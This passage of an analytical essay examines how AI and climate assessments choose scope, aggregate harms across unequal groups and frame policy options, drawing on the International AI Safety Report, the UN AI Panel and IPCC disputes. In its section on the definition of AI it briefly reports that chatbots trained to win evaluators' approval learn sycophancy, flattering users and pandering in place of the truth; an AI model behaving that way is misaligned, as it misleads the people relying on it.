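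The report still mentions both topics briefly. It notes how unevenly people in different regions have adopted AI, and in a foreword, India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that the edition reviews "concentration of power". He also calls fair access to computing power and data essential, though the report no longer has a section on the subject.

### What the dropped sections contained

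The interim section on the research gap, little more than a page long, included the concern that because a few mostly American companies dominate development, AI systems used worldwide might primarily reflect "the values, cultures and goals of large Western corporations". The 2025 section omits that concern and concentrates on things that are easier to count. It reports that American institutions developed 56 per cent of the notable general-purpose models of 2023. A leading AI chip cost $20,000 to $30,000, and companies typically used thousands or tens of thousands of them to train a leading model.

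Bengio also reported that attempts to close the gap had not succeeded and that there was no evidence that training programmes had helped poorer countries produce significant models. Both editions described "ghost work", the hidden and often precarious labour of people, many in poorer countries, who label data and screen graphic content for AI companies.

According to the 2025 edition, Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled 67 per cent of cloud computing, which most AI developers have to rent. Both early editions paired this kind of market power with "single points of failure", the danger that a flaw in one widely used model could disrupt banks and hospitals at the same time. The two problems call for different remedies. A bank regulator can address a single point of failure by requiring a backup system, which can leave the dominant companies' profits intact. Choosing a topic therefore also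 involves choosing which version of it to examine.

The environment section grew the most. Combining several estimates, the writers attributed a small share of global energy-related greenhouse gas emissions to AI, between 0.1 and 0.28 per cent. Some local figures were large. For example, data centres of all kinds used over 20 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2023. An Irish electricity customer and a climate negotiator would draw quite different conclusions from this section.

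On privacy, the 2025 report distinguished leaks of training data, leaks of what users type in, and snooping with AI tools. It also said researchers had found no evidence of widespread violations, which might be a reason to give the subject less space. The copyright sections covered creators' consent, pay and control over their work, as well as a safety problem. Companies that fear lawsuits disclose less about their training data, which makes it harder for outsiders to study the safety of their models. Dropping copyright therefore also removed information that could have helped readers worried about frontier AI.

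### The reasons for narrowing

Bengio and colleagues cite the uncertainty at the frontier and the UN Panel's wider remit as reasons for narrowing the scope. Their third reason is the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit and which emphasised safety risks at the frontier. An assessor who follows the agenda of the governments that commissioned the work can reasonably claim not to have favoured anyone. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the declaration also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The governments' agenda covered both kinds of risk, and they chose to focus on the frontier after what Bengio calls "extensive consultation".

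Their test, whether a risk arises at the frontier, doesn't fully explain which of the old sections they kept. Scams and non-consensual sexual images still have a section, although criminals can produce both with cheap and fairly old models. Market concentration no longer has one, although in 2025 the writers traced it largely to the cost of building frontier models, which they also named as the main reason for the research gap. It seems reasonable to exclude these as facts about an industry rather than effects of what a model can do, but the writers kept the section on labour, even though AI's effect on jobs also depends heavily on how firms and labour laws work.

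In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025), who studies the safety of software-based systems at Delft University of Technology, had already objected that the January 2025 edition listed risks without discussing how complete the list was or what process had produced it. He also thought that it treated safety too much as a technical property of models. Engineers in his field study the whole system, including operators, managers and the organisations around them. For example, a hospital chatbot that gives bad advice is a different hazard when a nurse checks every answer than when nobody does.

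Bengio and colleagues list Dobbe among the informal reviewers of the 2026 edition, so they evidently did not ignore him. They now state a criterion for what belongs in the report, which answers part of his complaint, but the example of market concentration suggests that the criterion alone does little to determine what gets included.

Another limit is that the interim edition set out to assess the risks of AI and mostly left aside its benefits, as did its successors. This focus suits a country that already has plenty of AI and worries about what could go wrong. For a country with very little AI, the main danger may be missing out. The report came closest to assessing that danger in its section on the research gap.

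### The UN Panel's wider coverage

Assessors can also try to avoid favouring anyone by covering nearly everything. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) comes closer to this. Three of its eight main findings concern the concentration of AI and countries' unequal capacity to shape it, subjects that had just lost their sections in the AI Safety Report.

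According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15 per cent and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. Private firms produced 91 per cent of that year's notable models. The United Nations counted 59 notable models from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else, which makes the American share about 55 per cent. The AI Safety Report had given 54 per cent for 2022 and 56 per cent for 2023, using somewhat different definitions of a model. The research gap had not closed, so that was not why the report's 2026 edition dropped it.

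The Panel also reports a finding by the UN's trade and development agency that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, do not take part in the major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The Panel's main point is that access differs from capacity. A health ministry can buy access to a foreign model and still be unable to inspect it, adapt it fully to local languages or stop the supplier from withdrawing it.

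None of these findings is a judgment about fairness, which supports the case that assessments can stay neutral. Anyone can check whether the American share is 75 per cent without first deciding whether 75 per cent is too much. Assessors can therefore report who holds the resources and let governments judge the result. They could also stay neutral by leaving the subject out, but that is probably not the best way.

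Some of the Panel's findings about inequality are also findings about safety. Models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. A patient could die from such an error, but a report on frontier risks could easily miss it because less advanced models can make it too.

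Covering more domains leaves less room for each. The Panel's findings on its seven domains fill eighteen pages, and its members say they concentrated on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks instead of trying to cover them all.

### The military exclusion

The General Assembly limited the Panel's work to "the non-military domain" in resolution 79/325, so the United Nations report does not address military AI or autonomous weapons. The Panel also reads this limit as excluding the misuse of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military domain. The Panel could therefore assess the danger of a private group using an AI model to make a pathogen, but apparently not the danger of an army doing the same with that model.

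This exclusion shows the weakness of leaving the agenda to governments, which run the armies and wrote the rule that exempts their own conduct from the assessment. A civilian in a war zone would hardly call that rule neutral between her and the people choosing the targets. But states with large military AI programmes might well have refused to create a panel that could examine those programmes, and a panel with a limited scope is more useful than none. The Panel at least states the exclusion under its own heading and quotes the resolution, so readers know what is missing and who excluded it.

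### Gaps in the evidence

Other gaps are harder to notice because nobody chose them. According to the United Nations report, the evidence on AI's effects is concentrated in rich, English-language settings. Economists have mostly studied advanced economies, large firms and formal jobs. The Panel warns that policy based on this research may not work where two thirds of the world's workers live.

Assessors who summarise published research depend on what other people have chosen to study and found the money for. Suppose AI causes the same harm in two regions, each independent study has a 30 per cent chance of detecting it, and assessors call a harm established once three studies have found it. The chance of establishing the harm is about 96 per cent in a region with 20 studies, but just under 3 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) in a region with three, because all three must find it.

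These invented figures illustrate Elabbar's objection to a single standard of evidence. The difference between 96 and 3 per cent comes entirely from where researchers happened to work. Real assessors also consider the quality of studies and how far results from one place apply to another.

Even measurements of inequality can have this problem. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues noted that the usual measures of the research gap count papers in leading journals and conferences, all of which publish in English. Researchers from poorer countries often can't get a visa for the conference or afford the journal's fees. These measures therefore count a Brazilian team that publishes good work in Portuguese the same as a team that did no work. This may exaggerate the research gap and hide one of its causes. Bengio and colleagues also found biological and chemical risks hard to assess, partly because much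 of the relevant research is classified.

The Panel has tried to compensate. Its members come from every UN region, and they cite work on AI tools for health workers in Rwanda and Kenya, and an estimate that people have turned images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South into sexual deepfakes. They also list the areas where they cannot yet draw confident conclusions. A careful reader of that list can avoid mistaking missing evidence for safety, but a government in a little-studied country still cannot learn from it what is happening there, and may have the least money to find out for itself.

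### The dispute over the definition of AI

Assessors also make a choice when they define their subject. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the definition of AI in the Panel's report leaves out the people who build it.

Salvaggio compares several official definitions of AI systems. In 2019 the OECD wrote that they pursue "human-defined objectives" and are "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU restored "designed to operate" in its AI Act of 2024. The UN Panel then described AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentioned neither designers nor objectives. Salvaggio thinks the Panel made a political choice while trying to be neutral. If the system is the only actor in the definition, he argues, policymakers will look at what it can do and overlook the company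 that built it that way. He also connects the wording to Bengio's warnings about catastrophic risk, which he thinks advertise the power of the industry's products.

He is right about the definition. In the sentences after it, people appear only as the source of the "cultural traces" from which models learn. Wording elsewhere sometimes supports him too. The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. In the interim edition, Bengio had explained that developers often train chatbots to produce text that human evaluators rate highly, and that a chatbot can thereby learn to pander instead of telling the truth.

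Salvaggio also claims that much of the rest of the report undermines the Panel's finding that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm. That claim is harder to defend, because the United Nations report discusses those decisions repeatedly and, after its definition, leaves little doubt that companies make them. It describes persuasion by AI as "engineered, not inevitable" and says that many choices about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". It also says that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, so assurance depends mostly on "developer goodwill".

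The link to Bengio's views is speculative, because forty people produced the report and the OECD had dropped "human-defined" nearly three years earlier. A more practical worry is that officials copy definitions. The wording in the EU's AI Act closely follows the OECD's, and a ministry could borrow the Panel's definition without reading its findings about developers. The Panel could have added that people design and train these systems. Nobody disputes this, so leaving it out did not make the definition more neutral.

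### Division of labour

The best defence of the 2026 edition's narrow scope is that no single report can cover everything well. The 2025 edition had eleven pages on the environment, enough to separate the energy used to train models from the energy used to run them, and global effects from local ones. The UN Panel had room for little more than a bullet point. Experts on cyberattacks may also have nothing useful to add about water supplies. Bengio and colleagues stated at least part of what they were leaving out and named a body they expected to cover it. If that body does cover it, the narrow scope need not hurt anyone.

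In February 2026 this was only a forecast, since the Panel had published nothing. Its July report shows that the forecast was right for some subjects. The report covers the research gap and market concentration prominently and includes bias and privacy in its findings on human rights. The Panel plans a separate brief on the environment. Copyright got the weakest coverage. The report says that legal clarity about copyrighted training data would attract investors, and it raises the question of how copyright law will adapt to AI. Neither point is a finding about the writers and artists whose work companies have used. The AI Safety Report had dropped its section on copyright, and the Panel's report does not have one either.

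Critics of a narrow scope worry that the subjects experts assess will get the attention and the money. The effect on attention is easier to show, because the British government and its partners timed the three editions for the AI summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, which gave ministers a new list of risks as they met. There is little direct evidence about money, but a case from the 2025 environment section shows how a gap in knowledge can shape a law. Google and Meta reported in 2022 that using AI systems took 60 to 70 per cent of the energy of their AI work, far more than training them. Yet Bengio noted that the EU's reporting rules concentrate on training, and attributed this to a lack of broader data.

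A report can fairly give some risks more attention than others. If an AI-assisted biological attack could kill millions of people, a report that gave equal space to copyright would serve almost nobody well, including most of the novelists whose copyright is at stake. This is a strong argument for concentrating on risks from the most advanced AI systems. But it depends on ranking harms by severity and likelihood, and people who rank them differently would choose different risks to assess. The writers can defend their choice as sensible, but they can't claim it involved no judgement about priorities.

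The two bodies also overlap more than a division of labour suggests. Besides Bengio, at least four members of the UN Panel have worked on the AI Safety Report as writers or advisers. The Panel cites the 2026 edition for several central points, including the evidence dilemma and how safety assurance depends on developers' goodwill. Because they share these people, the two bodies could easily compare their tables of contents before they publish and say which subjects neither will cover.

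## Adding up gains and losses across unequal people

The third premise in the case for separation is that assessors can add up harms and benefits without taking an ethical view. IPCC economists unintentionally tested this premise when they put a price on the deaths that climate change would cause.

### The 1995 dispute over the value of a life

Economists price deaths by finding out what people would pay to make them slightly less likely. In an example from the IPCC's *The Use of Average Damages* (2001), each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to lower their risk of death by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $1 million for a measure that saves one life on average, so economists value a "statistical life" at $1 million.

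Poorer people can pay less, so this method gives their lives a lower value. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that economists working on the IPCC's second assessment used values from $1.5 million in the richest countries down to $100,000 in poorer developing ones. At these values, a flood that killed 1,000 people would add $1.5 billion to the estimate of global damage if it struck one of the richest countries, and $100 million if it struck a poor one. The economist David Pearce of University College London was a lead author of the chapter. The Indian magazine Down To Earth also listed R. K. Pachauri of the Tata Energy Research Institute among the economists, so the team was not entirely from the global North.

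The economists had a reasonable case, because willingness to pay reflects what people want to do with the money they have. A country of 10 million people might have an average income of $4,000 and 80,000 deaths a year. If it valued every life at $1.5 million, those deaths would amount to a loss of $120 billion a year, three times its national income. A government that took this figure literally would spend money that families need for food and schools on small reductions in risk. David Pearce told Times Higher Education that with equal values "we would end up allocating all our national income to life-saving".

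On 24 March 1995, shortly before a climate conference in Berlin, India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to his counterparts to reject the theory that the value of a life should be proportional to income. In the letter, which opens the Global Commons Institute's *GCI submission to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Working Group Three* (1995), he called the economists' procedures "absurd and discriminatory". He argued that developing countries had no responsibility for causing climate change, and that converting their losses into dollars at market exchange rates made the losses look even smaller.

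Michael Grubb, an IPCC author, later concluded in *Stick to the Target* that the governments were basically right. He thought unequal values made sense when one government chose among its own projects, but not when some countries inflicted damage on others. This seems to me the decisive objection. The question was how much deaths in the imaginary country above should count when richer countries decided how far to cut their emissions. Nobody was asking that country to spend $1.5 million per life, which it could not afford.

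Campaigners attacked the damage estimate as well as the method. The economists put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 per cent of world output, and Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, pointed out that preventing the doubling would supposedly cost more than 2 per cent. Governments could easily conclude that doing little was cheaper. David Pearce denied that his work was a blueprint for inaction and had often called for action in his own name.

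Meyer and Cooper (1995), in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, asked how much compensation people would accept for a loss, an amount their income does not limit, instead of how much they would pay to avoid it. They valued every life at $1.5 million and put the damage in 2050 at 12 to 130 per cent of world output. Equal values explain only part of the increase, because they also allowed for faster warming and added deaths from malaria and malnutrition that the draft had left out.

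They also caught a plain mistake. The economists had adjusted damage in poor countries for local prices, but then divided it by unadjusted national incomes. Three of the economists later published corrected figures, which lowered the chapter's top estimate for developing and transition countries from 9 to 7 per cent of national income. The mistake had made those countries' losses look larger, so it is hard to see as bias against them.

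In July 1995 delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the summary of the chapter at a meeting in Geneva. They wanted a common value for all lives, preferably the highest one. David Pearce refused to revise the chapter and described the dispute as "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He said that a common value might be legitimate but was not what the IPCC had asked for, and that there was no scientific basis for choosing the highest. He was right about the highest value, but there was no scientific basis for leaving the values unequal either. According to The Independent (1995), the draft documents included an acknowledgement that the calculations "reflect discrimination against the less well off".

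Governments approved a different summary later that year, but the chapter kept its method and its total. In the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, the governments stated that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries. They replaced the narrow total with "a few per cent of world GDP". They added that valuing every life at a global average could leave the total unchanged but would markedly raise developing countries' share of it, and that using the rich-country value for everyone would raise the total several-fold. David Pearce formally dissented from the summary.

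On this point the governments' text was more neutral than the economists', because readers could learn from it whether a different ethical view would raise or lower the result. But in a review of the full volume, Costanza (1997) predicted that, despite the caveats, readers would remember the damage estimate for developed countries of 1 to 2 per cent of national income.

### Equity weights

An equity weight is a factor that makes a dollar lost by a poor person count for more than a dollar lost by a rich one. Suppose two groups of equal size have incomes of $40,000 and $4,000 a person, and climate change costs everyone 1 per cent of their income. The richer people lose $400 each and the poorer people $40 each, so the poorer group bears 9 per cent of the damage in dollars.

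A common way to weight these losses is to divide the mean income, here $22,000, by each person's income. The weight is 0.55 for the richer group and 5.5 for the poorer one, so both losses become $220. The poorer group now bears 50 per cent of the weighted damage, although the evidence about the climate and both groups is unchanged.

This weight assumes that a dollar matters ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. Economists who disagree can raise the weight to a power, usually called e:

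weight = (mean income / own income)^e

With e at zero, every dollar counts the same. As e rises, losses to poorer people count for more.

| e | Richer group's loss | Poorer group's loss | Sum | Poorer group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | $400 | $40 | $440 | 9% |
| 0.5 | $297 | $94 | $391 | 24% |
| 1 | $220 | $220 | $440 | 50% |
| 1.5 | $163 | $516 | $679 | 76% |

Economists studying climate damage have commonly used values of e between 1 and 1.5, though some evidence from household behaviour points to about 0.8. Such evidence can show how much people value an extra dollar as they grow richer, but not how much a government should care about foreigners.

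Leaving weights out of a sum sets them all to one, so the first row is not neutral, even though it seems to add nothing to the data. *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages* (Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce, 1997) proposes equity weights as a correction for anyone who considers the existing distribution of income unfair. An economist who adds up the dollars without this correction therefore assumes that the distribution is fair, or that its unfairness does not matter for the purpose. This is a considerable concession from Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce, who all helped write the disputed chapter.

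They also answered the campaigners by pointing out that equity weights do not always raise the total. Fankhauser's estimates put the unweighted damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at $322 billion a year. With weights, the total falls to $316 billion when e is 0.5, but rises to $405 billion when e is 1 and $622 billion when e is 1.5. The three economists also found that valuing the same harm equally everywhere fits many reasonable ethical views but conflicts with other defensible ones.

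Even economists who agree on e can report very different totals, depending on whether they measure losses in dollars as a richer or a poorer person values them. In the worked example, the richer person's valuation gives weights of 1 and 10 and a sum of $800, while the poorer person's gives weights of 0.1 and 1 and a sum of $80. The shares stay at 50 per cent, but a minister comparing the damage with the cost of preventing it might act on $800 and ignore $80. According to *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change*, this choice of reference region can change estimates of the damage from carbon dioxide by a factor of about 100.

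The usual defence of unweighted totals is the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, under which a policy is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Economists can then maximise the total and leave fairness to the tax system. This is fairly sensible in a country with a tax system, but no institution collects money from the winners of climate change and pays the losers. In 1995 governments noted in the IPCC summary that separating efficiency from equity is valid for policy only if institutions to redistribute the costs exist or can be created.

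When the US Environmental Protection Agency revised its estimate of the damage done by each extra tonne of carbon dioxide in 2023, it valued lives by willingness to pay, without equity weights. In *The value of life in the social cost of carbon* (2024), the philosopher John Broome objects that the agency avoided comparing one person's wellbeing with another's by relying on the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which he says economists discredited 70 years ago. He suggests using a year of healthy life as the common unit, on the reasonable but imperfect assumption that it does everyone about the same amount of good.

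The IPCC moved towards equal values. In 2001 it explained that analysts could apply one average value, around $1 million, to every life, which was equivalent to using weights with e set at 1. It suggested that this "may be a way" to reflect the equal value of lives. In its next assessment, the IPCC (2007) described the same passage as a recommendation to treat all human beings as equal. Most readers will prefer this to the values of 1995, but it is an ethical position, and a body that promises only to describe the literature had now advised economists to adopt it. The IPCC later gave such questions their own chapter, *Social, Economic and Ethical Concepts and Methods* (Kolstad, Urama and colleagues, 2014). Broome co-wrote it, and Betz, who defends the value-free ideal, contributed to it.

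### Methane and the choice of a time horizon

Assessors also have to add up harms that happen at different times. Economists normally discount future damage, so $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth $370 today at a rate of 1 per cent a year, but only $7.60 at 5 per cent. Choosing the rate involves a judgement about future generations. The measure that climate scientists use to convert methane into carbon dioxide involves a similar judgement, though fewer people would expect to find one there.

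Tonne for tonne, methane warms the planet far more than carbon dioxide, but it lasts only about 12 years on average, while much of the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. To compare them, scientists usually add up the heat each gas traps over a fixed period. In the IPCC's 2013 report on the physical science, a tonne of methane equals 84 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years but only 28 over 100 years. Scientists can also compare the temperature change that remains after 100 years, and by that measure a tonne of methane equals about 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

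Suppose an industrial country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1 million tonnes of methane, while a farming country with many cattle and rice fields emits 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 3 million of methane. The table converts these emissions into millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

| Measure | Industrial country | Farming country |
|---|---|---|
| Heat trapped over 20 years | 184 | 272 |
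| Heat trapped over 100 years | 128 | 104 |
| Temperature change after 100 years | 104 | 32 |

The farming country pollutes more than the industrial country over 20 years but less over 100. On the last measure, its emissions are less than a third of the industrial country's. Real countries do not divide so neatly into rich and poor, since a short horizon would make both Brazil and New Zealand look like larger polluters.

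The IPCC wrote in 2013 that no scientific argument favours 100 years over other periods, and that the choice is a value judgement about how much weight to give effects at different times. It published figures for more than one period. Governments then chose the 100-year figure for reporting under the Paris Agreement, as they had under the Kyoto Protocol. This is close to how the separation should work, and it went more smoothly than the pricing of lives. One reason may be that few newspaper readers know what a conversion factor is. Once 100 years became standard, most people who saw a national total had no reason to suspect that it depended on a choice of period.

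### Averages in AI assessments

Assessors of AI can make similar judgements by reporting an average, without putting a price on anything. Suppose AI makes everyone in the same two groups, with incomes of $40,000 and $4,000, 1 per cent more productive. If everyone's pay rises to match, the average gain is $220. If the poorer group gains nothing, the average is still $200. Leaving out half the people lowers the average by only 9 per cent, because an average in dollars mostly measures what happens to people who already earn a lot.

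An average can also hide losses. The UN Panel contrasted falling employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI with effects close to zero in Denmark. The studies' methods may explain part of the difference, but an average of the two countries would describe neither. The gap in the United States has since become clearer. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers.

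Their title contains two findings that would be hard to express in a single total. If those young people made up 2 per cent of a workforce and the whole gap came from lost jobs, total employment would fall by less than 0.4 per cent. A finance minister and a 23-year-old programmer looking for a first job could reasonably disagree about whether that is small.

Totals over long periods have the same weakness. In its summary for the July report, the UN Panel said that over 60 per cent of the jobs people held in 2018 were new since 1945. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will permanently leave too little work for people to do. It is less comforting to someone who loses a job at 50, because the new jobs of the next 73 years will mostly go to other people. The Panel did say that the gains depend on investment in skills and labour-market institutions, and warned that without it AI could shift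 wealth from workers to owners of capital.

An average safety score depends on whether it gives equal weight to each question or to each language. Models are less safe in languages with little text to learn from, as the Panel's examples from Tigrinya show. Suppose a chatbot handles medical questions safely 99 per cent of the time in English and 80 per cent of the time in a low-resource language, and 95 per cent of the questions are in English. Averaged over questions, it is safe about 98 per cent of the time. Averaged over the two languages, it is safe 89.5 per cent of the time. A company would naturally average over questions, since that predicts how many complaints it will receive. But people stop using a chatbot that serves them badly, so poor performance in a language reduces that language's weight in this score.

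Setting a threshold for catastrophic risk also requires a rule for adding up harms. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI's 2025 framework for managing severe risks set the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

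The counts of deaths avoid the problem of 1995, because a death in Ethiopia counts the same as one in California. The dollar figures still give more weight to richer victims. If an attack destroyed property worth one year's income for each victim, it would reach $1 billion after 25,000 victims with incomes of $40,000, but only after 250,000 victims with incomes of $4,000. A limit on single incidents also leaves out harms that happen to one person at a time. Mistranslated prescriptions could kill far more than 50 people in a year without crossing the threshold. Legislators and companies chose these thresholds, but an assessor who reports only the probability of crossing one has adopted its way of weighting harms.

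### Publishing results by group

It is usually best to report gains and losses separately for each group, without adding them into a total. This would have prevented much of the 1995 dispute, because the number of deaths expected in each region is a factual estimate, however uncertain, and can be reported without converting it into dollars.

But somebody has to choose the groups. Suppose that AI changes incomes in four groups of equal size as follows.

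| | Younger workers | Older workers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | −6% | +4% | −1% |
| Poor country | +3% | −1% | +1% |
| Average | −1.5% | +1.5% | 0% |

An assessor who groups people by country will report a modest shift from rich to poor, while one who groups them by age will report a modest shift from young to old. Neither will reveal that the biggest winners and losers live in the same country. Both averages are correct, and each would help a different party in a negotiation. Governments know this, and in 2014 they fought over whether the IPCC could group countries by income.

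Publishing all four cells solves the problem here, but the number of cells grows quickly as more characteristics are included. Dividing people by the 193 UN member states, five age bands and two sexes gives 1,930 groups, even without language or occupation. Many of these groups would contain too few people, or have too little research about them, for a reliable estimate. Assessors will have to leave some groups out, but before seeing the results they can ask governments and affected people which groups matter to them. This makes it harder to choose groups that support a convenient conclusion.

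Withholding the total also doesn't stop people from calculating one. An official who receives a column of dollar losses will probably add it up, counting every dollar equally. It may be better to print several totals, as in the table of equity weights, and state the ethical assumption behind each. Assessors would still choose which weights to show, and readers might treat the middle row as the scientific answer. But a government that wants a single number would have to pick a row, and could then explain its choice to the people who lose by it.

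## Describing policy options without recommending one

A government that knows who would lose from a risk still has to decide what to do about it. According to the fourth premise in the case for separation, assessors can describe the government's options without steering its choice. They mostly use conditional findings, which state what follows if governments adopt a given goal. The IPCC's best-known examples are its pathways, modelled courses of events that reach a stated goal, such as keeping warming below 2°C. Governments choose the goal, but researchers supply most of the many other assumptions a model needs to produce a pathway.

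### How a model finds the cheapest route

Integrated assessment models represent the economy, energy, land use and the climate in one set of equations. A modeller enters forecasts of each region's population and income, the costs of different technologies and a limit on emissions. Many models then calculate which combination of cuts meets the limit at the lowest total cost for the world.

Suppose that a rich region and a poor region must together cut emissions by 4 billion tonnes a year. Each makes its cheapest cuts first, so every further tonne costs more. In the rich region, each billion tonnes of cuts adds $60 to the cost of the next tonne. In the poor region it adds $20. If the rich region cuts R billion tonnes and the poor region cuts P, the total cost in billions of dollars is:

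30R² + 10P²

The total is lowest when the next tonne costs the same in both regions, because otherwise the world could save money by moving some of the cuts to the cheaper region:

60R = 20P

Since R and P add up to 4, the rich region cuts 1 billion tonnes and the poor region cuts 3 billion. Cutting one more tonne then costs $60 in either region, so a worldwide carbon price of $60 per tonne would produce the same cuts. The table compares this option with two others.

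| Route | Cuts, rich / poor (billion tonnes) | Rich region pays | Poor region pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 1 / 3 | $30 billion | $90 billion | $120 billion |
| Equal cuts | 2 / 2 | $120 billion | $40 billion | $160 billion |
| Cheapest, with a $70 billion payment from rich to poor | 1 / 3 | $100 billion | $20 billion | $120 billion |

The cheapest route saves $40 billion compared with equal cuts, but the poor region pays three quarters of the bill. With the payment, both regions do better than under equal cuts. A model that only minimises total cost ranks the first and third routes equally, because a payment between regions leaves the total unchanged. *Fairness considerations in global mitigation investments* accordingly describes the IPCC's cost-effective pathways as "agnostic" about who should finance them.

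Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures*, cite estimates that real payments would range from a few hundred billion dollars to trillions, and note that such transfers face political opposition. A government that adopts the cheapest route and ignores the payment has chosen the option in the first row of the table, even if the modellers intended the third.

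A region's energy use in a model depends heavily on the income forecasts that modellers enter. If the forecasts keep the region poor, its people buy little energy. A uniform carbon price can then reduce their use further, since it takes a larger share of a small income. Modellers can prevent this by requiring, for example, that everyone has enough energy for a decent life, but they have to choose to add that requirement.

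### Who gets the energy

*Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman, 2024) measures how unequal the futures are in 556 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C and divide the world into ten regions. The scenarios came from 21 models, according to a briefing with the same title (Jayaraman, Kanitkar and Mythri, 2023). The researchers averaged the results for each region, mostly for the year 2050.

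On average, North Americans in 2050 use six to eight times as much energy per person as people in sub-Saharan Africa, and about five times as much as South Asians. These figures include renewable energy, so the gap does not come only from limits on burning coal. Income per person reaches only about $9,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $18,000 in South Asia, in 2010 dollars adjusted for local prices. In the scenarios that keep warming closest to 1.5°C, every developing region starts cutting emissions by 2022.

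*Existing climate mitigation scenarios perpetuate colonial inequalities* (Hickel and Slameršak, 2022) examined 172 scenarios from a slightly older collection compiled for research on the 1.5°C goal. In these scenarios, people in the global North use 119 gigajoules of energy a year on average in 2100, and people in the global South use 52. The gap falls below 30 gigajoules in only 11 of the 172 scenarios, and even in those the North uses 40 per cent more. This count is useful because an average alone cannot show whether some scenarios are much fairer than the rest.

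Both groups want the pathways to change, and their figures need interpretation. Energy use is an imperfect measure of wellbeing, because a cold country needs more heating and an efficient one can do more with each gigajoule. Jayaraman and colleagues also object that 65 to 85 per cent of the carbon removal in the 1.5°C scenarios takes place in developing countries. These countries have more than four fifths of the world's people, so the share is not excessive by population alone. It looks unfair if responsibility depends on past emissions, because developed countries produced 44 per cent of emissions between 1990 and 2019, excluding land use. The critics therefore also rely on a principle of fairness, though they state theirs openly.

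In the summary of its 2022 report on cutting emissions, the IPCC did warn that most modelled pathways "do not make explicit assumptions about global equity". *No Equity in the IPCC AR6 Global Modelled Scenarios*, a poster by Jayaraman and Kanitkar for the UN climate convention, calls such qualifiers weak because they do not convey how unequal the regional results are. The complaint is fair, because a negotiator learns from the caveat that the models do not account for equity, but not that the energy gap between North America and sub-Saharan Africa is at least sixfold.

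Researchers submitted 2,425 scenarios to the IPCC, which kept 1,202 that met technical criteria, such as running to 2100 and covering the three main greenhouse gases. None of the criteria concerned fairness, and a single research project supplied 49 per cent of the scenarios that passed. The number of scenarios that share a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature is likely or necessary.

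### The modellers' reply

Pachauri and colleagues accept much of this. Most of them work at well-resourced institutions in the global North, and several have contributed to the IPCC's reports on cutting emissions. They write that models tend to minimise cost by default when a scenario's storyline doesn't specify what is fair, and that this can produce inequitable outcomes. They also say that readers sometimes mistake the uniform carbon price, which modellers often justify as a diagnostic tool, for a policy proposal. But they maintain that modellers can include fairness if asked, for example by setting different carbon prices in different regions or by dividing the carbon budget according to an agreed principle before the calculation starts.

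They also point out that much of the research uses a "middle-of-the-road" storyline, in which income inequality falls about twice as fast as it has in recent years. The pathways are therefore less equal than the critics want, but possibly more equal than the future we are heading toward, which complicates the charge that they perpetuate inequality.

Scheifinger, Brutschin and colleagues, in *Exploring patterns of distributional justice in global climate change mitigation scenarios*, tested 574 scenarios from the Sixth Assessment against five ideas of justice, including giving priority to the worst off, reducing inequality, bringing everyone above a minimum and keeping everyone below a maximum. For household energy, 71 per cent of the scenarios fitted at least one idea on the stricter of two tests, most commonly priority for the worst off. They found no sign that the method of calculation,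 including cost minimisation, prevented a scenario from fitting any of the ideas.

This result is compatible with the critics' figures. If one region's energy use rises from 20 to 30 gigajoules a person while another's falls from 130 to 119, the worse-off region has gained and the better-off one has lost, but the better-off region still uses about four times as much. A scenario also has five chances to pass, because it is tested against five ideas of justice. Scheifinger and colleagues say that most scenarios fit by default because of the storyline, not because anyone set out to model a just future. Their paper shares several authors with Pachauri's essay, so the two works are not independent.

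The test also found that none of the 305 scenarios that reported meat consumption kept every region below a limit set slightly above the World Health Organization's recommendations. A government might well reject such a limit, but it could not learn from these scenarios what the limit would achieve.

### Bioenergy with carbon capture

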